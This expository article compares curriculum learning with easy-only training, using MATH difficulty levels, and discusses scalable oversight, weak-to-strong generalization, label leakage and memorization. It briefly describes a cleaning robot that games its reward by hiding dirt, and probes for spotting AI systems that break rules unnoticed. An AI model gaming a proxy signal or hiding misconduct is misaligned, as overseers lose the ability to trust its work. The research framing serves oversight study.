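# Easy-to-Hard Curricula and Easy-Only Training: Two Supervision Regimes and What Each Shows About Hard Problems

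## What curricula and easy-only training are

Curriculum learning and easy-only training both use easy problems to make a machine-learning model better at hard ones, so they are easy to confuse. A curriculum is a training schedule that starts with easy examples and ends with the full range of problems the model should handle, including hard ones with correct answers. In easy-only training, the model receives correct answers only to easy problems, and researchers then test it on hard ones. Curricula are the older idea, with roots in schooling and animal training. Interest in easy-only training is more recent and comes largely from AI safety, where the worry is that people will have to supervise AI systems on tasks whose results they cannot reliably check.

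### Labels, training and testing on five levels of maths

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American high-school math contests and rated each one's difficulty from 1 to 5. The ratings are based on how hard humans find a problem compared with others in the same subject, so the easiest geometry problems are level 1 and the hardest are level 5. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble plus three identical yellow ones, and the solver must count the different pairs he could pick. There is one all-yellow pair and there are six mixed ones, so the answer is 7. A label is the correct answer that comes with an example, so this problem's label is 7. MATH also includes a full written solution to every problem, which can serve as a more detailed label.

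*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) splits the MATH dataset into easy problems (levels 1 to 3) and hard problems (levels 4 and 5). The ratio of problems across the five levels is roughly 1:2:2:3:3, so slightly more than half are hard. The label "hard" is now a matter of convention, because systems from Google and OpenAI solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. MATH remains useful for this kind of experiment because it has difficulty tags and answers that a program can check.

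Before a language model reaches such problems, it has already learned general patterns in pretraining, from billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model questions with their solutions, at level 2 for example, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make those solutions more likely outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and the developer's software gives each one a reward, a score that is high for a good output and low for a bad one. In mathematics, a program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with the label. This reward depends on the label as much as supervised fine-tuning does, so a model rewarded for correct final answers at level 5 has had level 5 supervision, even if it never saw a written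 solution.

Researchers test what the model has learned on a held-out test, a set of problems kept out of training. Hendrycks and colleagues reserved 5,000 of their 12,500 problems for this. A program compares the final answer, which sits in a marked box, with the label, and treats 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. Testing therefore requires labels too, so a researcher who tests on levels 4 and 5 has those answers and chooses to withhold them from training. In the situation that easy-only experiments imitate, nobody has the answers to the hard problems.

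### The formal definition of a curriculum

In *Curriculum Learning*, Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) gave the definition that later work starts from. They trace the idea back to at least 1993, when Jeffrey Elman trained a small neural network on a simple grammar and increased the difficulty as it learned.

Let $z$ stand for one training example. In supervised learning $z$ is a pair $(x, y)$: a question $x$ and its label $y$. Let $P(z)$ be the target training distribution, meaning the mix of examples from which the model should ultimately learn. Training advances along a parameter $\lambda$ that runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and at each point every example has a weight $W_\lambda(z)$ between 0 and 1. The weights turn the target distribution into the distribution from which the model draws its examples at that moment:

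$$Q_\lambda(z) \propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z)$$

The sequence of distributions $Q_\lambda$ is a curriculum if it meets three conditions, which Wang, Chen and Zhu (2020), in *A Survey on Curriculum Learning*, number in this order:

1. The entropy of the distributions rises: $H(Q_\lambda) < H(Q_{\lambda+\varepsilon})$ for all $\varepsilon > 0$. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads over different examples.
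2. No example's weight ever falls: $W_{\lambda+\varepsilon}(z) \geq W_\lambda(z)$ for all $z$.
3. The last distribution is the target distribution: $Q_1(z) = P(z)$, because by then every weight has reached 1.

A curriculum could introduce 1,100 problems in MATH's proportions (100, 200, 200, 300 and 300 from Levels 1 to 5) over three stages, with every problem in the pool equally likely to be sampled.

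| Stage | Levels in the pool | Problems | Entropy (bits) | Weight of a level 5 problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–3 | 500 | 8.97 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–4 | 800 | 9.64 | 0 |
| 3 | 1–5 | 1,100 | 10.10 | 1 |

When all items are equally likely, the entropy is the base-2 logarithm of their number, so it rises whenever the pool grows. The second condition applies to weights, so a problem's chance of selection can still drop. Each level 1 problem keeps a weight of 1 throughout, but the chance of drawing it falls from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,100 as other problems join the pool. Two stages would also be enough for a curriculum, and Bengio and colleagues used an easy set followed by the target set in some of their experiments.

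The third condition separates a curriculum from easy-only training. Bengio and colleagues came to it from optimization, treating a curriculum as a kind of continuation method, which minimizes a difficult cost function by first minimizing a smoothed version of it and then gradually changing that version into the original. The goal is a low value of the original cost, so a run that stops partway has minimized a different function.

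For the five-level problems, every pair $(x, y)$ in the target set has weight 1 at $\lambda = 1$, including 600 questions from levels 4 and 5 with their answers. A developer who cannot label these questions cannot run the last stage. The definition takes $P$ as given, so it does not guarantee that the labels are right. Wang and colleagues describe a class of uses in which the hard examples are the badly labelled ones, and early training on clean data limits the harm they do. The comparison with easy-only training is cleanest where the hard labels are correct, as competition answers generally are.

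A developer might train on level 1, then on levels 1 and 2, then on levels 1 to 3, and stop. The pool grows from 100 problems to 300 to 500, so the entropy rises, and no weight falls. This schedule meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because its last distribution covers three levels and the target covers five. If $P$ were redefined as levels 1 to 3, the schedule would be a curriculum for easy problems, and a test on level 5 would fall outside its target distribution. Calling a schedule a curriculum is therefore uninformative unless the reader knows its target distribution, especially since some later definitions drop the third condition.

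### Easy-only training

The truncated schedule is an example of easy-only training, in which a model gets labels or rewards only for easy problems and is then tested on hard ones. The definition depends on the hardest labelled level, which is the highest difficulty at which the training data have correct labels, and not on the order of the easy problems. The hardest labelled level is 3 for the truncated schedule and 5 for the full curriculum.

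Researchers usually call the result easy-to-hard generalization. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) defines it as performance on hard test data after fine-tuning on easy data alone. Its definition of fine-tuning includes placing eight or ten solved easy problems in the model's prompt. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) applies the term to a model that trains on three-step planning problems and is then tested on five-step ones.

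Easy-only experiments differ in how they use the hard questions. Hase and colleagues train the model on easy data and use the hard questions only for testing. Sun and colleagues include level 4 and 5 questions in the training set without their answers, to imitate a field with many solved problems and some famous open ones. Both designs count as easy-only because a question without an answer doesn't show whether an attempt at it is right.

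These experiments test whether people can supervise a model only on problems they can handle and still get one that does well on problems they cannot. The evidence is mixed. On questions ranging from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics, Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy data often did almost as well on the hard questions as models trained on hard data. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, sorted each of six datasets into ten difficulty bands. They found that training on one band helped mostly with neighbouring bands, and that a wide gap between training and test difficulty could leave a model worse off than no training.

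The two groups also measured difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues relied mainly on human measures such as school grade, while Kordi and colleagues ranked problems by how well thousands of language models had done on them. On most datasets the two kinds of ranking barely agree. If the experiment is motivated by a shortage of human labels, a human measure seems the better choice, because the missing labels are the ones people cannot supply.

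### Scalable oversight and the missing final stage

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described the shortage as the problem of scalable oversight in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their example is a robot that cleans an office. Its designers want it to maximize how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the designers use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user seems pleased or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot can do well on such a signal without achieving the real goal, for example by sweeping the mess under the rug. In this version, scalable oversight is the problem of training a system to behave well when the true objective is impractical to check often.

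One of their formulations is a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes, but the researchers judge it on all of them. They suggest a first experiment that gives the reward on a random 10% of episodes. The equivalent for the 1,100 maths problems would be to label a random 110, of which about 60 would come from levels 4 and 5. The hardest labelled level would still be 5, and a developer could arrange the 110 problems into a small curriculum. In this simple form, the 2016 problem is a shortage of labels at every level, which easy-only training does not model.

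When tasks become too hard for people to label reliably, the shortage of labels is concentrated in the hard tasks. Hase and colleagues cite a finding that physicists who have or are pursuing doctorates can get as many as 40% of sufficiently specialized physics questions wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues imagine an assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no person could reliably judge safe or unsafe to run. Later definitions of scalable oversight have moved towards such cases. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites the 2016 definition alongside one from 2022 by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, who define the problem as supervising systems that may be better than humans at most of the relevant skills.

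If nobody can label the hard problems, the target distribution $Q_1$ of labelled pairs $(x, y)$ does not exist, and the curriculum has no final stage. However carefully the developer orders the easy problems, training still stops at level 3. This holds only where checking an answer is about as difficult as finding it. If a program can verify the result, as with much of mathematics and code, the developer can reward correct answers to hard problems even if no person could have solved them.

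Hase's lecture slides, *Scalable Reward Learning*, distinguish two broad responses. One is to improve people's ability to evaluate, for instance by having AI systems debate in front of a human judge. The other, which includes easy-only training, is to get the model to generalize correctly from the supervision people can already give. *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a frontier laboratory using formal protocols of the first kind in production. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors, reports that frontier developers increasingly use AI less formally to oversee AI internally, and that their staff may struggle to verify this oversight.

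Weak-to-strong generalization also belongs to the second group, but its labels differ from those in easy-only training. Burns and colleagues, at OpenAI, used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor, had it label examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels. On the maths problems, such a supervisor would label everything from level 1 to level 5 and get many of the hard ones wrong, whereas easy-only training provides clean labels at levels 1 to 3 and none above. A strong model with a weak supervisor may therefore learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes, while an easy-only model may learn a method that works at level 3 but fails at level 5. Burns and colleagues study the easy-only case separately, in an appendix, and class it as covariate shift, meaning that the questions change between training and testing while the rule that links a question to its correct answer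 stays the same. Jan Leike, a co-author, wrote in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* that using weak-to-strong generalization on tasks nobody can evaluate involves a "leap of faith". Easy-only training involves the same leap once the hard answers are really missing and no held-out test is possible.

A curriculum changes the order in which a model receives its supervision. Easy-only training removes part of that supervision.

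## Classifying a training setup by the supervision its hard problems receive

Curricula and easy-only training are two of at least six common ways to train a model on problems of mixed difficulty. Researchers usually describe a setup by how difficult its training data are, which leaves open how much correct information about the hard answers reached the model. Four questions settle most cases:

1. Do hard problems appear in training at all?
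2. If so, do they come with correct labels, labels that are often wrong, scores from another model, or nothing?
3. Does a program check the model's final answers to them?
4. Did the researchers use hard labels to choose a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) or any other setting?

A reader has to ask these questions of each trained model, because one paper often compares several regimes. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) trains probes, small classifiers that use a language model's internal activity to sort statements into true and false. One probe learns from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, another from unlabelled solutions to maths word problems, and a hybrid from both. The paper then tests all three on word problems.

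### Finding the hard problems and their labels

Whether hard problems appear in training depends on how researchers define "hard". In *Projected Distillation* (2026), a problem is hard if the model gets it wrong 16 times out of 16 before training. By that standard, only 1.63% of the training problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, are hard for the model Qwen3-8B. MATH has 1,991 hard problems for Qwen3-8B and 4,046 for OLMo-2-7B, a model of similar size. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) uses two other filters. One keeps 5,399 problems with a difficulty rating of at least 8.5 out of 10, and the other keeps 6,702 that a separate 32-billion-parameter model solves less than 19% of the time. Each filter produces a hard-only training set, but a problem that passes one filter may well fail another.

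"Easy" can also mean easy to check. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) compares training on 2,000 "easy-to-verify" problems with training on 2,000 "hard-to-verify" ones, and the two sets differ in answer format. A program can compare two numbers more reliably than two loosely worded expressions. A very difficult problem can have a single number as its answer, so a model trained on easy-to-verify problems may still receive plenty of supervision on hard problems.

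Besides the main dataset, training data includes solved problems in the prompt and the examples used to train an evaluator, or reward model, that scores candidate answers. If the evaluator learned from level 5 labels, its scores pass level 5 supervision on to the model it scores.

The difference between correct and noisy labels is one of degree. Even experts get many specialized questions wrong, so a reader should find out how many people checked each hard label.

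Labels can also come from the model itself. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes an earlier method, TTRL, that trains a model on a whole test set and uses the model's most frequent answer to each question as the label. Nobody supplies a correct answer, so this is not hard supervision, even though the model trains on the hard questions.

Data without labels can still contain answers. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on conversations and several candidate replies, but left out which reply people had preferred. They acknowledge that this could still leak information, because people or stronger models had written some of the replies.

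### Six regimes

The table places the 1,100 MATH problems from the earlier example (500 from levels 1 to 3 and 600 from levels 4 and 5) in each regime.

| Regime | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | Hardest labelled level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order over all labelled data | 500 problems with answers | 600 with answers, mixed in from the start | 5 |
| Curriculum | 500 with answers, from the start | 600 with answers, added later | 5 |
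| Hard-only | Nothing | 600 with answers | 5 |
| Easy-only | 500 with answers | Nothing | 3 |
| Easy labels plus unlabelled hard questions | 500 with answers | 600 questions without answers | 3 |
| Noisy labels on hard problems | 500 with answers, nearly all correct | 600 with answers, many of them wrong | 5, but unreliable above 3 |

Reinforcement learning fits into the same rows. For example, a setup belongs in the top row if a program rewards correct answers to all 1,100 problems, presented in random order.

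Some experiments fall into more than one row, though their papers don't point this out. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) trained five models, one on each of five difficulty levels, and tested them all on a set with equal numbers of problems from every level. The models trained on levels 4 and 5 did better on average than those trained on easier levels, which the paper describes as failing to generalize upward. Under the split used here, three of these models are easy-only and two are hard-only. For the level 1 model, 80% of the test problems are harder than its training data, and for the level 5 model none are. The average therefore mixes easy-to-hard with hard-to-easy generalization, and measuring the first requires separate scores for levels 4 and 5. In the wider dispute over whether easy or hard training data work better, Kordi and colleagues similarly complain that many of the studies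 divide problems only coarsely into easy and hard.

Training on unlabelled hard questions can also hurt performance. Canavan and colleagues tested whether probes could tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random safe sequence scores higher than a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the unlabelled training sequences were safe, no method that used them scored above 0.75. The easy-only probe was not trained on those sequences, so their imbalance could not affect it. It scored 0.87 on the larger of two language models but 0.67 on the smaller one, below the 0.75 that an unsupervised probe reached with balanced data.

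### One labeller, two kinds of dataset

Peter Hase described easy-only training and noisy labels as two ends of a continuum in a 2024 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. He imagines a labeller who gives a probability for each possible answer and is calibrated, so that answers given a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. On an easy question with four options, the labeller writes (1, 0, 0, 0). On a question entirely beyond them, they write (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The entropy of these probabilities is 0 bits for the easy question and 2 bits for the hard one, so it can be used to sort questions by how unsure the labeller is.

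Suppose the 1,100 problems had four options each, and the labeller was certain of the answers at levels 1 to 3, 70% sure of one answer at level 4 with the other 30% spread evenly over the remaining options, and purely guessing on level 5 problems. The dataset then depends on where the researcher stops accepting labels.

| Highest entropy accepted | Problems kept | Expected wrong labels | Result |
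|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 500 | 0 | Easy-only |
| 1.36 bits | 800 | 90 (11%) | In between |
| 2 bits | 1,100 | 315 (29%) | Noisy labels on hard problems |

The labeller's knowledge is the same in every row. In Hase's account, the weak labeller in weak-to-strong experiments differs a little, missing some easy problems and getting a few hard ones right, but the main change is that the researcher keeps the uncertain items.

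The argument depends on the labeller being well calibrated. A labeller who is confidently wrong about some level 5 problems writes (1, 0, 0, 0) for them too, and those labels pass the strictest cutoff. The resulting dataset would look like easy-only data but contain wrong labels on hard problems, and the labeller would be unable to notice.

Burns and colleagues tried a version of this filter, keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which their weak supervisor was most confident. The weak labels were usually well calibrated, yet filtering helped only when they were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, and stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. This suggests that uncertain labels can be worth keeping, and that the best cutoff depends on how inaccurate the labels are. It does not settle whether clean easy data beat noisy data that cover all the problems, because the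 filter also removed at least 80% of the training set.

### Solved hard problems in pretraining text

A model fine-tuned only on levels 1 to 3 may already have been trained on many solved level 5 problems during pretraining. Hase and colleagues could not verify that their test questions were absent from the pretraining data of the models they used, and they note that this affects all research on open language models.

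Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for this by giving models only the beginning of each problem. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed a MATH problem about perfect powers word for word and answered it correctly (7). When a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, was given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, it reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and answered correctly in 53.6%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B, from a different developer, were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a test released in May 2025, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

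Sun and colleagues also test on MATH-500, but with models descended from Llama 2, which Wu and colleagues did not audit. It is therefore unclear how much memorization contributed to Sun and colleagues' results.

Wu and colleagues also found that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its accuracy on MATH-500, while random rewards did little for Llama or harmed it. They attribute the Qwen gain to training that prompted the model to retrieve memorized answers. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. In an easy-only experiment, a gain at level 5 after training on levels 1 to 3 could also come from memorized answers. A useful control would be to train a second copy of the model on the same easy problems with random rewards, because any gain this copy made on hard problems could not come from the easy labels.

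A model can pass the cut-off test even if it has read a paraphrase of the problem. An exact reconstruction, however, is strong evidence that it has seen the problem. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes partial-prompt completion as a high-precision signal that misses some overlap, and recommends combining it with exact and fuzzy text matching and with newly released tests. Hase and colleagues recommend test sets that are private or were collected after the model's pretraining data ends. One of the tests in *Structure Over Scale* uses 60 recent problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, so each problem is worth 1.7 percentage points in a single run.

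A fresh test rules out memorized answers, but the model may still have learned how to solve level 5 problems from other worked examples. Synthetic tasks offer more control over this. For their clean test, Wu and colleagues wrote a generator that produces arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained and validated at the same length, either five steps or ten, so their experiment is not easy-only. The same generator would support an easy-only design, such as training on five steps and testing on ten.

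Another option is to use a model pretrained without classification labels. Burns and colleagues did this with image models, which they supervised using an older image classifier, AlexNet. One model reached 64.2% accuracy when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct labels, while AlexNet itself reached 56.6%. Pretraining leakage therefore cannot fully explain weak-to-strong generalization. However, the experiment used noisy labels on ordinary images, so it did not test generalization from easy problems to hard ones.

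### Rewards that contain the answer

The stored answers that an automatic reward is based on are labels even if no person wrote them. In the arithmetic experiments, for example, the generator computed them.

A graded reward can reveal more than a simple right or wrong. Exact matches were too rare to be useful on these problems, whose answers often run to many decimal places, so Wu and colleagues scored the model's answer $a$ against the true answer $b$ by distance:

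$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 100, an answer of 100.4 earns a reward of $1 - 0.2 - 0.002 = 0.798$ and an answer of 100.2 earns 0.899, so the model gets more reward as its answers get closer.

Conversely, hard problems can have labels that contribute nothing to training. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) points out that a model never receives a non-zero reward if it never finds a correct solution. It reformulates hard problems and schedules the new versions by the model's progress. With this method, up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods. A setup with stored answers to level 5 problems still has a hardest labelled level of 5, but it may behave much like an easy-only run if the model solves almost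 none of them. Researchers should therefore report the share of hard problems on which the model ever earned a reward.

A reader can detect this channel by checking whether the reward program needs reference answers to hard questions. If it does, the model is receiving hard supervision. Researchers can close the channel by restricting these rewards to easy problems and scoring hard ones, if at all, with an evaluator trained only on easy labels.

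### Checkpoints and settings

Labels on hard problems can influence a model that never trains on them, through the choices its developers make. Sun and colleagues, for example, choose their reinforcement-learning checkpoints using a validation set that spans all five difficulty levels.

Burns and colleagues tested the effect of using true labels to choose when to stop training. They took the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels, and measured how much of it weak supervision recovers. On language tasks, stopping at the checkpoint with the best true test accuracy recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than stopping according to the weak labels. They call this use of true labels "cheating" and do not count it as a valid method. For their main language experiments, they stopped according to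 the weak labels and tuned settings only on smaller models and 8 of the 22 datasets. They checked their methods against the true answers many times during development, but kept their largest model and about half the language tasks out of that process.

Labels can also leak through the choice of settings. Canavan and colleagues do not let their methods use, during training, how many of the hard examples are true or which misleading features they contain. Yet they take their probes' input from the layer of the language model where one unsupervised method did best on GSM8K, and measuring that requires labels. An unsupervised probe also does not identify which of its two groups is the true one, so they choose whichever direction gives the higher AUROC. This choice adds only one bit of information, but it turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7. Their main finding, that the methods perform poorly under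 realistic conditions, still holds because leaked labels would only make the methods look better.

The usual fix is to choose checkpoints and settings on easy problems only, and to fix the rule before looking at any scores on hard problems. The drawback is that the best checkpoint for level 3 may not be the best for level 5. Hase argued in his interview that if good behaviour appears only after exactly the right amount of training, the supervision has not really identified it. In his own experiments, more training on clean easy data generally kept improving performance on hard data, although his team did not analyse this closely. His argument suggests that the choice of checkpoint matters little if accuracy on hard problems is still rising or flat at the end of training.

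### Tasks that no person can solve

Some of these channels would disappear if nobody could solve the hard problems. Pretraining text would contain no worked solutions to them, only solutions to related problems. Burns and colleagues expect that knowledge beyond human level may be harder to draw out of a model because the model would never have seen people demonstrate it. Hase similarly distinguishes between steering a system that probably knows how to do a task and asking it for something truly novel, where there may be no reason to think it already knows how. Most easy-only experiments on existing benchmarks are closer to the steering case.

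Comparison with a stored answer would also be impossible, but automatic checking would still work wherever a program can judge a solution without knowing the answer, as a proof checker can. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* trains a model on the single problem it wants to solve, using a reward that a program computes on a continuous scale, to find one exceptional solution. This is hard supervision, though nobody needs to know the best solution in advance. The method does not yet work where the reward is only right or wrong, or where no program can check the result.

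If people cannot solve the hard problems, developers cannot build a validation set of them with correct answers. They could reuse settings that worked on hard problems people can solve, but they could not directly confirm that those settings suit the new task. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using unsupervised methods to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. They warn that without correct labels for such cases, a method's failure could stay hidden until it led to a catastrophe.

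## What the classical curriculum experiments compared

The best-known curriculum experiments come from image classification and word prediction, where researchers had labels for every example, including the hard ones. They tested whether the order of training examples affects how fast a model learns or how accurate it becomes. Each study trained several groups of models, or arms, that differed mainly in their schedules. A result's implications for hard examples depend on which labelled data each arm used in its last stage and which examples were in the test set.

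### Shapes and word prediction

Bengio and colleagues, who formally defined curriculum learning in 2009, also ran its most cited experiment. They trained a neural network to classify small greyscale images as rectangles, ellipses or triangles, using two labelled sets of 10,000 images each. The easy set had only squares, circles and equilateral triangles, while the target set had rectangles, ellipses and triangles of all proportions.

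The baseline arm trained on the target set from the start. Each curriculum arm trained on the easy set for between 2 and 128 epochs (an epoch is one pass through 10,000 images) and then switched to the target set. Training ran for at most 256 epochs and stopped early if the error on a separate validation set reached its minimum. Each arm had 20 runs with different random starting points, and the test always used 5,000 new target images. Switching at epoch 128, the latest switch tested, gave the lowest error.

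Bengio and colleagues gave the baseline an advantage by choosing the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the network's size to suit it. But the baseline had only 10,000 different labelled images, while the curriculum arms had 20,000, so the researchers also trained a network on both sets mixed together. That network's error was still significantly higher than the best curriculum's, and about the same as that of a curriculum that switched at epoch 16.

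The mixed arm is the right comparator for a curriculum gain because it had the same labelled images. However, the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of order, because half of the mixed arm's training data were easy images throughout, whereas the second stage of the curriculum matched the test set exactly. The experiment supports the conclusion that starting with simple shapes helped the network on general shapes, provided that it then trained on labelled general shapes.

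The word-prediction experiment had a similar design on a much larger scale. The network learned to rank possible next words using 631 million five-word stretches of Wikipedia. In its first pass, the curriculum arm skipped any stretch with a word outside the 5,000 most common, which left 270 million. The limit rose by 5,000 words with each pass until it reached 20,000, the vocabulary that the baseline used throughout. The test used 10,000 new stretches covering the full vocabulary and measured the average logarithm of the rank the model gave the correct word. Lower is better, and the curriculum scored 2.78 against the baseline's 2.83. If these are natural logarithms, the correct word typically ranked about 16th with the curriculum and 17th without it, out of 20,000. The difference is statistically significant but small. Rare words also needed no human labeling here, because the label is the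 next word in the text.

*Learning to Execute* (2014) trained recurrent networks to predict the output of short computer programs. The programs were harder when they had longer numbers and more deeply nested code. A simple easy-to-hard schedule sometimes did worse than training on the target difficulty throughout, but a strategy that combined this schedule with mixed difficulties beat target-difficulty training in every setting.

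### A test where "easy" meant less noisy

Bengio and colleagues published one result for a model trained only on easy examples. They generated points from two overlapping clouds, one for each class, and trained a support vector machine on 50 of them to separate the classes with a straight line. An example counted as easy if it lay on the correct side of the best possible dividing line. Averaged over 50 runs, training only on easy examples gave an error of 16.3%, against 17.1% for ordinary training.

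The clouds overlap so much that even the best line misclassifies about 15.9% of points. Dropping the hard examples removed about two-thirds of the error above that minimum.

A hard example in this experiment is one whose label contradicts the best rule, such as a class A point that lies among the class B points. A classifier could get it right only by getting its neighbours wrong. Removing these points is like deleting maths questions with misprints in the answer key. The test points came from the same two clouds as the training points, so the classifier didn't have to extend a method to anything more complex. Picking out the easy points also required knowing the best dividing line, which is the solution to the task. The experiment is therefore good evidence that misleading labels slow learning, but it provides almost no evidence about easy-to-hard generalization.

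A companion experiment used only correct labels and varied the order of the examples. A perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, learned a rule that depended on only some of its inputs. In the easiest examples all the irrelevant inputs were zero, and in the hardest none were. One group of perceptrons trained from easy to hard and another in random order, and both covered the full range of difficulty. After 200 examples, the easy-to-hard group made fewer errors on average.

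### Difficulty ranked by another network

In the shapes experiment, a person decided which images were easy. Weinshall, Cohen and Amir (2018) automated this step in *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning*. They passed each training image through a large network that had already learned to recognize objects, and trained a simple classifier on that network's internal activity. The more confidently the classifier classified an image, the easier they ranked it. They then trained a smaller network, starting with the easiest images and increasing the share of harder ones in steps until they were sampling uniformly from all the training data.

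The classical curriculum experiments compared an easy-to-hard curriculum, the reverse order, the same schedule with a random ranking, and ordinary training. The random ranking shows whether a gain comes from the order of difficulty or from starting with a small dataset. The experiments tested each method on all the test images for each task.

Networks trained with the curriculum always learned faster at first, but their final accuracy was higher only under certain conditions. On five kinds of small mammal from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a network with 1.2 million parameters reached the same final accuracy with or without the curriculum, while a network with only 4,557 parameters reached a higher one with it. The final gain was also larger for tasks with similar classes, such as the small mammals, than for an easy task that combined camels, clocks, buses,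 dolphins and orchids. Too much regularization, which restricts how closely a network can fit its data, hurt networks in every training condition, but least in the curriculum condition.

Hacohen and Weinshall (2019), in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, pointed out a weakness in these results. Starting with a small, easy subset has an effect similar to raising the learning rate, so a curriculum can outperform the baseline simply because the baseline's learning rate was too low. The 2018 study had not tuned the learning rate separately for each arm. Hacohen and Weinshall did, tried a similar number of settings for each arm, and confirmed the results with separate validation data.

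The gains held in all six of their test cases. They were larger on CIFAR-100 than on the easier CIFAR-10, and smaller but still significant with a stronger network. A random ranking did no better than ordinary training, which suggests that the order of difficulty caused the gains. Most of the benefit came early, and a schedule with a single switch from a small fraction of the easiest images to the whole dataset did about as well as a gradual one. For the small mammals, they searched over first stages of 100 to 375 of the 2,500 training images (4% to 15%).

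Theory also suggests that speed is the more dependable gain. In a convex problem, training cannot get stuck in a false minimum, so ordinary training reaches the best solution anyway. *Theory of Curriculum Learning, with Convex Loss Functions* (Weinshall and Amir, 2018) therefore analysed only the rate of learning. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2021) modelled a version of the 2009 perceptron experiment and found that a curriculum sped up learning when the network used each example only once. But when the network trained on each stage until it stopped improving, the curriculum had no effect, because the last stage alone determined the solution. This result covers simple networks, and the shapes experiment suggests that deeper ones can retain traces of earlier stages.

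Both image studies also used labels for the hard images before training began, because the classifier that ranked the images had learned from the labels of the whole training set. Without labels for hard examples, researchers would need another way to sort the data, such as asking people how sure they are of each answer.

### Curriculum, reverse, random and standard order

In the largest of the classical comparisons, *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers. They scored each image's difficulty by how reliably other networks classified it correctly without having trained on it. A pacing function set how much of the dataset was available at each point in training. They tried 180 pacing functions with each of three orders: easy to hard, hard to easy, and random. A fourth arm had the whole dataset from the start.

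With a normal training budget of about 100 epochs, no order was significantly better than standard training on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Many schedules beat the average standard run, but chance alone would produce this. If 180 settings are equally good, the best of them will typically score about 2.7 standard deviations above their shared average. A fair comparison with the best of many curricula needs a baseline with a similar number of attempts, so Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur trained 540 standard models, grouped them in threes to match the three runs per schedule, and took the best of the 180 group averages. Against this baseline, the apparent advantage disappeared.

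A short training budget was one of two conditions that changed the result. The easy-to-hard order beat standard training at 1,760 steps (about five epochs), and by more at 352 steps (about one epoch), while the reverse order did not beat it at either budget. At 352 steps, a random order with a growing dataset also beat standard training, so some of the gain came from growing the dataset gradually.

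The other condition was label noise. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur shuffled the labels of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the CIFAR-100 training images, and the easy-to-hard order performed best by a large margin at every level. Mislabelled images rank as hard under their score because other networks don't predict the wrong labels. At 20% and 60% noise, the best schedules never used any of the mislabelled images. This repeats the linear-classifier result on a larger scale. The model gains from avoiding bad labels, and the correctly labelled images that remain still include difficult ones.

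These winning schedules are not curricula in the strict sense, because they never reach the full dataset. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur's 180 pacing functions include 30 that would need 1.6 times the available training time to reach it. One that starts with 20% of the images and grows linearly ends with 70%. In the easy-to-hard arm, the hardest 30% of images then never enter training, so the run is easy-only in form. The study's test scores cover all the test images together, so they do not show how well these models did on the hard ones.

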